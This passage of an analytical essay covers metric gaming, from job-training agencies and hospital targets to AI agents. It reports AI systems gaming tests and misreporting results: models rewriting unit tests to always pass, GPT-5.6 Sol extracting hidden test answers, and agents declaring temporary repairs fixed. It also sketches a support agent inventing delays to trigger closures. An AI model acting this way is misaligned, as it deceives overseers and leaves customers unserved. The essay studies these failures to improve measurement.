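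The end of the year gave agencies another choice. An agency would have some trainees who had finished but were still out of work, and it could count them this year or next. Let N be the number of people whose enrolment it had already ended this year, Nₑ the number of those who had jobs, and S the employment rate it needed for an award. If it was above the standard, it could add

n₁ = Nₑ/S − N

unemployed trainees before its rate fell below S. Suppose the standard is 60%, the agency has already counted 100 people, and 10 more are waiting without work (the figures are illustrative).

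- If 70 of the 100 have jobs, the agency can count all 10 now, because its rate will still be about 64%.
- If 63 have jobs, it can count 5 now and must hold the other 5 until next year.
- If 55 have jobs, it has already missed the award, so it counts all 10 now and starts the next year without them.

Agencies behaved much as this predicts. Near the end of the year, agencies that were far above or far below the standard released their unemployed trainees sooner.

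Courty and Marschke found that this gaming harmed the organisation's true goal. Training raised earnings less in the agencies that used these strategies more. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less. The first comparison is weak evidence by itself, because agencies that game more may also be worse run in other ways. Poor management is a less likely explanation for the June results, though June trainees could differ from others.

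The Department of Labor later replaced this measure with one taken three months after training. According to Heckman and colleagues, the change seems to have encouraged agencies to offer more intensive training, and may also have encouraged them to pay for things like transport so that people would still be in work on the follow-up date. The department also dropped a measure of cost per job placement, because officials thought it discouraged longer training. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, which was long and expensive and raised earnings less than the other main kinds, so the cost measure had apparently been useful in discouraging it.

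### Choosing which cases to take

The training agencies could also choose whom to enrol. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of finding a job without training and an 85% chance with it, while another has a 20% chance without it and a 45% chance with it. The second applicant gains five times as much from training, but an agency judged by its trainees' employment rate will prefer the first. Economists call this *cream skimming*. In the 1970s, Campbell had described much the same behaviour in employment offices.

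In their review *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, Barnow and Smith (2004) conclude that performance systems led to cream skimming and other strategic responses. Most of the evidence also suggested that the systems did not motivate agencies to increase the programmes' average benefit.

It is still difficult to show that a particular agency's choices did harm. Heckman and colleagues point out that applicants who are ready to work might also benefit most, so the data have to show both that the agency prefers them and that they benefit less than others. Who ends up in a programme also depends on eligibility rules, on who has heard of it and on who wants to take part, so an unbalanced intake may not be entirely the agency's doing.

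Hospitals can also be selective about whom they treat. In a 2003 study that Heckman and colleagues review, Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals in the United States began to treat less severely ill patients after public report cards were introduced, and concluded that the report cards did more harm than good. In schools, Figlio found that disruptive pupils were especially likely to be suspended during official testing periods.

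A company might make the same mistake if it compared support agents by the share of problems they solve. If agents can choose their conversations, the agent with the highest share may have picked the easiest customers. Assigning conversations at random would make the comparison much fairer.

### Relabelling cases and aiming at thresholds

An organisation that can't turn away a difficult case may be able to reclassify it. After Chicago introduced its accountability policy, schools placed more pupils in special education, and the district's official figures left out the scores of many such pupils. Some of the pupils placed there may have needed the extra help, so this kind of gaming is hard to prove in individual cases.

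A threshold also makes cases just below it unusually valuable. Chicago's probation rule counted the pupils who reached the national norm, so raising a pupil from far below it to slightly below it did not help the school. In an earlier version of their paper, Jacob and Levitt found that teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, the group just below the norm. Oettinger found a similar effect without cheating among university students, whose marks tended to cluster slightly above grade boundaries.

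English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Arriving even one second late counted as a failure, so a service could gain by recording a slightly late arrival as on time, or by putting a call it was likely to reach late in a less urgent category.

The government published star ratings that depended partly on this target, and chief executives of failing organisations risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe the wider system as targets combined with "an element of terror". They argue that it relied on the assumptions that part of performance could stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming didn't matter.

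Gaming probably did matter. According to the LSE, the university where Bevan worked, researchers at the health inspectorate found signs that hospitals and ambulance services had gamed their ratings. *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, in Public Finance, describes a later response to the target that needed no false records. Ambulance services sent more than one vehicle to the same call to be sure that one arrived in time, and stood down one in four vehicles before they got there. Less urgent patients, who had no target, sometimes waited several hours.

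### Where targets seem to have helped

The ambulance target also provides some of the better evidence in favour of targets. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the countries of the United Kingdom, which had a common target. England was the only one that made the target part of a public rating and the only one that met it, while the others missed it by large margins. Similarly, by 2002 hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, although funding and goals were broadly similar.

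In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS*, Bevan (2009) argues from this comparison that targets really improved care. The comparison's main weakness is that it relies on reported performance, which gaming would also have improved. But gaming would have to be very widespread to explain the whole difference, and it seems more likely that strong incentives produced both faster responses and some false reports.

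Jacob found that achievement in mathematics and reading rose sharply after Chicago's reforms, while teachers shifted attention away from science and social studies, where the stakes were lower. Only a small minority of classrooms showed signs of serious cheating, so cheating doesn't explain why the average rose.

Targets may have done better in these cases than at Wells Fargo because the measure was closer to what people wanted. A fast ambulance directly helps a patient with a heart attack, whereas an account the customer never asked for helps neither the customer nor, usually, the bank. It also matters how easy it is to fake the result compared with achieving it. A Wells Fargo employee could produce a sale with the customer's details and a brief transfer of funds, without involving the customer. There was less cheating in the mixed-grade classrooms, where it took more work.

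The work that a target leaves out also matters. The Gresham College lecture's account of helpline staff who learned to hit their target for minutes per query is a single anecdote. A pilot scheme at Jobcentre Plus, the British public employment agency, gives more systematic evidence about a service that also has to balance quantity and quality. The agency paid teams bonuses for meeting five targets, some of which it could measure more precisely than others. Burgess and colleagues found that the scheme affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on quality, which was measured less precisely. Heckman and colleagues treat this as evidence of marginal misallocation, which fits the theory that effort moves to whatever the employer can measure best. But the result doesn't show that quality got worse, and a manager might reasonably accept more placements of the same quality.

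Some employers seem to understand these problems. Gibbs and colleagues studied car dealership managers' contracts and found that firms gave less weight to measures that distorted behaviour, combined measures that complemented each other, and added bonuses based on a supervisor's judgement.

### Artificial agents have no job to lose

Heckman and colleagues classify gaming using a model in which agents do whatever raises the measure most, understand how the measure works, and have no conflicting preferences. Real employees often don't fit this description. Agents trained by reinforcement learning may fit parts of it better, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward, whether or not it is cheating.

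Some weaknesses in these measures would therefore remain if AI agents did the work. Any process that searched for profitable reporting dates could have found the 90-day window, even without the motive of a bonus. An AI agent could likewise have exploited Wells Fargo's funding condition, which employees could meet by themselves without any sign that the customer wanted the account.

How often people cheated is a much poorer guide, and we can infer very little from the 4–5% rate in Chicago about how often an artificial agent would game its measure. That rate depended on what teachers thought of cheating, how likely they were to be caught and what they had to lose. Some may have wanted to spare a child from repeating a year. Most teachers under the same pressure appear not to have cheated seriously, probably in part because of conscience and professional norms. An artificial agent may or may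 not have picked up something similar from human writing.

Punishment also affects people and AI agents differently. A bank employee who hears that colleagues have lost their jobs may stop opening false accounts, even if nobody has noticed theirs. If a company discards a version of its support agent for closing conversations early, that does not deter the next version. The company can change later behaviour only by training or selecting against what it detects, so a version that games the measure in a way the company can't detect may well stay in use. However, many copies of an agent can share one policy, so a company could correct a fault in all of them at once, whereas Wells Fargo had to deal with thousands of individual employees.

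A company can also look for gaming without knowing how its agent is doing it. Heckman and colleagues describe a test that compares the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after the measure starts to affect rewards. If agents respond by gaming, the correlation should fall. The test produced some evidence of this when the job-training programme introduced its follow-up measures. For a support agent, a company could investigate a random sample of conversations to find out which problems the agent had actually solved, then compare the results with its closure counts before and after it began training on closures.

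## How artificial agents game measures, and why stronger optimisation makes it worse

An AI agent can learn an exploit during training or work one out while doing a task. Training can produce an exploit as long as the agent's behaviour varies somewhat and the measure sometimes gives the wrong behaviour a higher score.

Suppose a company trains its support agent with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method for language models. The agent answers the same customer message several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

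advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Say that each group has eight answers, and an answer earns 1 point if it leads to a closed conversation within two minutes and 0 otherwise. With these illustrative figures, an exploit can take over as follows:

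1. The agent's answers vary, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. About 1% of the time, it sends a link to a help page and closes the conversation. A group of eight then has about an 8% chance of containing such an answer.
2. In one such group, the customer's problem is hard. The seven ordinary answers take longer than two minutes and earn nothing, while the link earns 1 point.
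3. The link's advantage is +2.6 and each ordinary answer's is −0.4, so the algorithm makes sending a link more likely.
4. Later groups contain more links, so the algorithm reinforces them more often. Once all eight answers are links, every advantage is zero and training stops changing the behaviour. By then the agent no longer produces the ordinary answers that the algorithm would need in order to reinforce something better.

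OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

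In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed this process in two small language models that they trained with GRPO to solve programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Wu and Tang let the models edit the tests but never suggested doing so.

Both models often rewrote the tests in the first ten or so training steps. Most attempts failed because the models' own programs couldn't pass the new tests. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with statements that print a message and always pass, and this soon became their main approach. The pattern appeared in five runs of each model, each with a different random seed.

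Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts helped the models learn what would pass. A simpler possibility is that a few of the printed messages happened to earn the reward and training reinforced them.

The models were more likely to return to hacking when honest work earned little reward. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, hacking began sooner at lower limits. A support agent might therefore be most likely to learn an exploit from customers whose problems it can't solve, such as the 30 in 100 who need a human in the example above.

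Wu and Tang also used pairs of ordinary sentences to extract patterns of internal activity for shortcuts, deception and being evaluated, then compared the models' activity with each pattern. The shortcut pattern distinguished hacked attempts from honest ones much better than the other two. This fits the idea that training can produce gaming without any plan to deceive, though such patterns are only rough evidence of what a model represents.

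These were small models, and Wu and Tang deliberately gave them access to the tests. They acknowledge that a developer can usually withhold that access.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied whether more capable agents game their measures more. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses and a video game) and mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

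In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and the proxy measured average speed instead of average commute time. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the motorway traffic never had to slow down. Average speed went up, but so did the average commute, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

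How often a proxy did harm seems to have depended on the kind of mistake in it. Proxies with the right components but the wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, while proxies that measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only some places, did harm in four out of five. Nine cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that designers should worry more about what to measure than about the exact weights.

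### Shortcuts worked out during a task

A capable language-model agent can also deliberately look for an exploit, using its instructions and any files it can access. Suppose a support agent's instructions mention that the system closes any conversation after ten minutes of silence. The agent could ask each customer for a document that takes longer than ten minutes to find. Earlier training may have inclined the agent to look for shortcuts, but it need never have rewarded this one.

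METR (2026), which tests AI models, reported in June that cheating had made it hard to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

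METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

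| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

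METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it didn't publish a rate. It also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying behaviour. If a later model is caught cheating less often, it may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. A developer that trained its models to lower the detected cheating rate would be optimising another proxy.

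### Repairs that work for a few minutes

A support agent scored on whether the customer seems satisfied at the end of the conversation might find a fix that lasts only until the next day. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a similar problem, repairing broken software services. An agent has an hour to find and fix the fault in a running application, and can at any time declare that it has finished.

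The benchmark then applies two hidden checks, and an agent must pass both. An outcome gate tests whether the service works correctly under continuing traffic for about three minutes. A safety gate restarts the service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to and left protected data intact.

Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 attempts with ten models. In 1,139 attempts the agent passed both gates, and in another 990 it passed only the outcome gate. Scoring the outcome alone would therefore have given a success rate of 71%, compared with 38% on both gates, and nearly half of the apparent successes would have been unsafe or temporary repairs. (The paper's totals don't entirely agree. Its analysis of failures covers 1,948 attempts, whereas these counts leave 1,861.)

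Much of this difference may have nothing to do with gaming, because an agent that misunderstands a fault can also produce a repair that doesn't last. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues made a fault that returned about once a second, so no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported a fix after a test change happened to succeed before the fault came back, so these reports look like honest mistakes. A support agent that asks "Is it working now?" could be wrong in the same way.

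To estimate how often the agents had really tried to game the checks, Fu and colleagues asked four language models to judge the transcripts. The most serious category covered strategies aimed at passing the checks instead of making the intended repair, such as deliberately using a temporary recovery in place of a lasting fix. These are the results for the 2,272 attempts that all four judges scored.

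| Judge | Suspicious or worse | Most serious category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The judges agreed more on how to rank the attempts by suspiciousness than on how suspicious an attempt had to be to count as gaming. Fu and colleagues don't claim that any one judge is the most accurate, and three of the four judges were also among the models they tested. Blatant gaming was probably uncommon on these tasks, but the rate could be anywhere from almost zero to a few per cent.

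Exploits may be more common on other tasks. Fu and colleagues report that agents bypassed the automatic checker in 10.2% of attempts on SWE-Marathon, a 2026 benchmark of very long software tasks. This rate isn't directly comparable with the other benchmark's, because the two differ in their tasks and in how they detect exploits.

The design of a task also affects whether agents game it. In an early version of one Incident-Arena task, the researchers accidentally left out some of the submission requirements, and Claude Opus 5 responded by running its own code on the machine that graded the work.

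Wang and colleagues call attacks on tests or graders environment-level exploits, and distinguish them from three subtler kinds of gaming. An agent can exaggerate surface features that tend to score well, such as length or flattery, give plausible reasoning for an answer it guessed, or exploit its judge's biases. For example, a support agent might write long apologies, invent a reason for refusing a refund, or word its notes to please an AI judge. Changing a ticket's status directly would be an environment-level exploit.

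Wang and colleagues argue that agents move towards attacking the environment as they become more capable. But Wu and Tang's small models tried to rewrite their tests from the first training step, which suggests that access to the tests can matter as much as capability.

### Why selection picks out errors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes an agent that optimises its proxy fully. Most agents stop well short of that, so it also matters how the gap between score and true value grows as they optimise. The gap can grow even if the measure's errors are random and no agent tries to exploit them.

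Suppose the company tries n versions of its support agent and keeps the one with the highest score. Each version's score S is its true value T plus an error X:

S = T + X.

Assume that T and X are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now consider all the versions with a particular score s. T and X have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so their averages among these versions must be equal. They also add up to s, so

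E[T | S = s] = E[X | S = s] = s/2,

where E[T | S = s] means the average of T among versions that score s. On average, half of any excess in the score is therefore error. If the variances differ, the share that is real is

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(X)),

so an error with four times the variance of the true value would leave only a fifth of the excess real.

The table gives the average result for the winning version as the company tries more of them. These are calculated from the assumptions above.

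| Versions tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

As the company tries more versions, the gap between the winner's score and its true value keeps growing, but the true value grows too. The company is therefore still right to try more versions if they are cheap, but it would be wrong to expect the winner to keep performing as well as it measured. If the company could select on true value directly, the winner would be about 41% better than the one chosen by score, however many versions it tried.

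If the error comes from luck, such as an easy week of customers, the company can find out by testing the winner again, and on average the score will fall by half. A retest won't reveal an exploit, because a version that scores well by closing conversations early will score well again the next week.

### How true value rose and then fell in experiments

In the selection example, the true value never falls, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that in practice it can fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large reward model as the true value. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on preference labels from the large one. They then optimised language models against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that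 the proxy scores highest.

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true score, R, fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

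The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the true score rises at first, and β determines how fast the gain shrinks with further optimisation. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the company generates about 1,400 answers. When it generates 60,000, more than 40 times as many, the gain falls to about 1.16.

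Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, which is normally a reason for caution, but they settled on the best-of-n curve using at most 1,000 answers and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true scores. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to raise the true score and to lower it, so the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods.

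Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with them the true value always rises with the score. Either the errors had a different distribution or something else caused the fall. A likely cause, which Wang and colleagues describe, is that optimisation pushes the agent towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model predicts poorly.

Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. The true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do worse on the true reward. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues' larger agents could learn behaviours that the smaller ones couldn't, such as holding a car on the slip road at the right moment. Both experiments are fairly old, and neither establishes how size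 affects gaming in current models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so a bias towards long answers was probably not the only weakness that training exploited.

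Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They derived a limit on the gain in true value that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit, because the data don't contain enough information about which answers are better.

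More data therefore helps, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41% if K is large enough.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true value and trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. The best true gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, which fitted far better than growth proportional to M or to the square root of M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the relationship with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxy.

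### Why rare, large errors matter

Whether more optimisation helps depends greatly on how likely very large errors are (the *tail* of the error). Suppose that, for the company that keeps the highest-scoring of n versions, one version in 1,000 has a logging fault that inflates its score. The inflation is much larger than the ordinary differences between versions, varies widely from one fault to another, and is unrelated to how well the version serves customers.

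With 12 versions, the fault rarely appears, and the winner's average true value is about 1.1, almost the same as before. With 100 versions, it is about 1.6. But with 1,000 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the fault, and the winner's average falls to about 0.8. With 10,000 versions, the winner is almost certainly the one with the largest fault, and on average its true value is no better than that of a version picked at random.

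Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. They call an error heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

where P(X > x) is the probability that the error exceeds x. In other words, the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution has light tails, because its chance of a very large value shrinks faster than that.

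Suppose that the error and the true value are independent, and consider only answers that score above some threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that what happens as the threshold rises depends on the tails:

- If the error has a sufficiently light tail, and there is no upper limit on the true value, the average true value of these answers grows without limit.
- If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, their average true value goes back to what it was with no optimisation at all.

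When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error, so it carries almost no information about the true value. Kwa and colleagues also show that penalising a policy for moving away from the original model may not prevent this, because the policy can still gain a very high average reward by giving an extremely overrated answer on rare occasions.

Optimising a measure can also leave the true value lower than it was at the start. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful. In their model, which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

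The error's tail matters less if the error depends on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and analyses a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. Optimisation then drives the true value towards zero, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

Even normally distributed errors can do harm under these conditions. Let Cov(T, X) be the covariance of the true value and the error, which is negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If both are normal, an extra point of score changes the average true value by

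(Var(T) + Cov(T, X)) / (Var(T) + Var(X) + 2Cov(T, X)).

This is negative if Cov(T, X) is below −Var(T), meaning that the error typically falls by more than one unit for each extra unit of true value. Better service then tends to get a lower score, and any selection on the score does harm. Closures per hour may behave somewhat like this. In the illustrative figures above, ending conversations early gave the fast closer both the most inflated score of the three and the worst service.

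### Evidence from real systems

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a language model were approximately normally distributed. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly, but the best they found scored only moderately above average, and a language model would almost never produce it. One test on random text was ambiguous.

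This is mildly good news, since light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. But two models are a small sample, and Kwa and colleagues think their independence assumption probably fails in practice. They also expect that future reward sources could have heavier tails. A company's count of closed tickets could be one such source if a fault in the ticketing system can record thousands of closures at once.

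Capping the reward prevents extreme scores but doesn't stop an agent from gaming it. In Wu and Tang's experiment, no program could earn more than 3.5 points. The models still rewrote the tests, because this earned the same reward as a correct solution and was much easier.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm, and that there should therefore be a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Gao and colleagues provide a partial counterexample, because their curve correctly predicted results well beyond the data they had used to choose it. But they could fit the curve only because they had a true score. Pan and colleagues' results support Maier and colleagues' argument, because in four cases the true reward fell so abruptly that the earlier trend would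 have given little warning.

There is now good evidence that current models sometimes exploit their measures in realistic software tasks. The evidence that true value rises and then falls with more optimisation comes mostly from experiments in which a simulator or another model supplied the true value. METR and Fu and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether more training on a measure would have made the same model game it more. To test this for a support agent, a company would have to save versions at several stages of training and audit a sample of conversations from each.

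## What customer-service metrics count, and what they miss

Checking by hand whether an agent solved each customer's problem takes a long time, so companies mostly rely on numbers their software already records. The table defines some common ones.

| Metric | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closures per hour | conversations closed ÷ hours worked | Ticket statuses and times |
| Average handling time | total time spent on conversations ÷ conversations | Start and end times |
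| Containment rate | conversations that never reach a human ÷ conversations | A record of handoffs |
| Claimed resolution rate | conversations where the customer gets an answer and asks for nothing more ÷ conversations | Transcripts |
| Confirmed resolution rate | conversations where the customer says the answer worked ÷ conversations | The customer's reply |
| Average satisfaction | sum of ratings ÷ number of ratings | A survey after the conversation |
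| Repeat contact rate | conversations followed by another about the same problem within a set period ÷ conversations | Customers' identities and problems, matched over time |
| Cost per conversation | support spending ÷ conversations | Accounts |
| Cost per resolution | support spending ÷ problems solved | Accounts and a count of solved problems |

*Deflection* usually means much the same as containment. Strictly, it is the number of customers who would have gone to a human if the agent hadn't been there, which a company can only estimate.

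These metrics can rank the fast closer, the careful agent and the over-escalator differently. To calculate them, we also assume, for illustration, that 40% of the customers whose problems the agent doesn't solve return to the same conversation within a week and the rest give up. We assume that 40% of the customers whose problems the agent does solve say so before they leave.

| Metric (illustrative figures) | Fast closer | Careful agent | Over-escalator |
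|---|---|---|---|
| Average handling time | 2 min | 4 min | 1 min |
| Containment rate | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Claimed resolution rate | 76% | 68% | 10% |
| Confirmed resolution rate | 16% | 26% | 4% |
| Repeat contact rate | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| Cost per conversation | $0.50 | $2.30 | $5.90 |
| Cost per resolution | $1.25 | $2.42 | $5.90 |

The two cost rows include only handling and escalation, which a support department pays for. They leave out the $20 that each unsolved problem costs the company elsewhere. With that included, the careful agent is the cheapest of the three, but it ranks first in the table only on confirmed resolution.

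### Speed and containment

Closures per hour and handling time both improve if an agent ends conversations early, but they treat escalation differently. In the example, a handoff doesn't count as a closure, so the agent that escalates too often has the lowest closure rate but also the shortest handling time. An agent scored on handling time can do very well by handing every customer to a human after one line, because the human's time isn't included in the agent's average.

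Containment has the opposite weakness. AWS's *AI agent metrics*, the documentation for Amazon's contact-centre software, defines the handoff rate as the percentage of an AI agent's contacts that escalate to a human or other support. The containment rate is roughly the percentage that don't. The easiest way to raise it is to make a human hard to reach, for instance by asking for the order number again whenever a customer asks for a person. Customers who give up count as contained, just like those whose problems the agent solved.

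### Whether silence counts as a resolution

The software company Intercom usually charges $0.99 for each outcome its AI support agent, Fin, achieves, so the definition of "resolution" determines what its clients pay. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to these charges, clients pay the same for a confirmed resolution, where the customer replies with something like "that helped", as for an assumed one, where the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

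| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Yes |
| The customer leaves silently after an answer | Yes |
| The customer leaves silently after a clarifying question | No |
| Fin hands over because the customer is frustrated or asks for a human | No |
| Fin hands over because the client's own procedure tells it to | Yes |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom deducts the charge |

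Intercom's terms for its AI agent, Fin, count a customer's silence after an answer as a resolution. A frustrated customer who leaves without replying is therefore counted as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates first. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the model launched in 2023 as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Stripe runs Intercom's billing, but Intercom's own terms are the better guide to what it charges for now.

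Two of the billing terms are also hard to reconcile. Sher writes that Intercom doesn't charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point. But if Fin is set up to collect information before a handoff, and the customer goes quiet after asking for a human, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

One decent reason to count silence as a resolution is that many satisfied customers leave without saying thank you. In the example, a provider paid only for confirmed resolutions would earn nothing for 60% of the problems its agent solved. But paying for silence favours the wrong policy. At $0.99 per resolution, the fast closer would earn $75.24 per 100 conversations and the careful agent $67.32. If the returning customers opened new conversations instead, the fast closer would earn $99, because the guide provides for no deduction.

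This assumes that handoffs earn nothing. If the client had written a procedure for every handoff, the careful agent would earn $97.02 and the over-escalator $99. The three policies are invented, so these sums aren't evidence of how Fin behaves. Clients can also look up each conversation they paid for, which should discourage the worst abuses.

Under the rule about clarifying questions, a provider earns $0.99 if the customer goes silent after the agent guesses at an answer, but nothing if the customer goes silent after the agent asks what they meant. An agent trained to maximise billed outcomes would therefore have a reason to guess when a customer seems likely to go silent.

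Confirmed resolution is harder to inflate, but an agent could keep asking "Did that help?" until the customer says yes just to end the conversation. Even a sincere yes can be premature, since a customer may thank the agent for a refund that never arrives.

A company can also ask a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. For its "goal success rate", AWS has a model read the record of each session and assess whether the agent met the customer's main objective with an accurate and complete result. This covers customers who give no feedback, but the assessment is based only on the session, so it can't show whether the problem came back the next day. The easiest way for an agent to raise the score is to write a record that reads well. AWS also has a completeness score, which counts a request as covered if the agent acknowledges it and says it intends to act. A promise would be enough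 to get credit, and nothing the agent does about the request after the customer's next message affects the score.

### Ratings, repeat contact and cost

Satisfaction ratings come from customers, so an agent can't rate its own work, but it can influence who answers the survey and when. The easiest method is to ask for a rating right after an apology or a promised refund, before the customer finds out whether anything has changed, and to end awkward conversations without asking. The average also leaves out customers who ignore the survey.

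The repeat contact rate is usually closer to an outcome measure, but a company can still lower it by making it harder for customers to get back in touch, filing their second contact under a different problem, or counting only chats when customers have started to phone. In the example, 36 of the 60 customers whose problems the fast closer leaves unsolved give up, so its repeat contact rate doesn't count them.

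Poor service can reduce the cost per conversation. Suppose a support team costs $1,000 a day and handles 1,000 conversations, so each costs $1. If the team starts leaving problems unsolved and 250 customers come back, the cost falls to $0.80 per conversation, provided the team can handle the extra conversations. Dividing by solved problems instead removes this effect, as long as the count of solved problems is accurate. An agent scored on cost per solved problem can still gain by solving the easy problems quickly and abandoning the rest, as the fast closer does at $1.25 per solved problem. With a $20 charge for each unsolved problem, the cost per solved problem becomes $31.25 for the fast closer, $3.47 for the careful agent and $5.90 for the over-escalator. To set this charge, the company needs to know how many problems were left unsolved and what each one costs, and its software may record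 neither.

### The Alibaba experiment

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI support agent on Taobao, its Chinese shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats from 647 customer-service workers, comparing speed, ratings and repeat contact in the same conversations.

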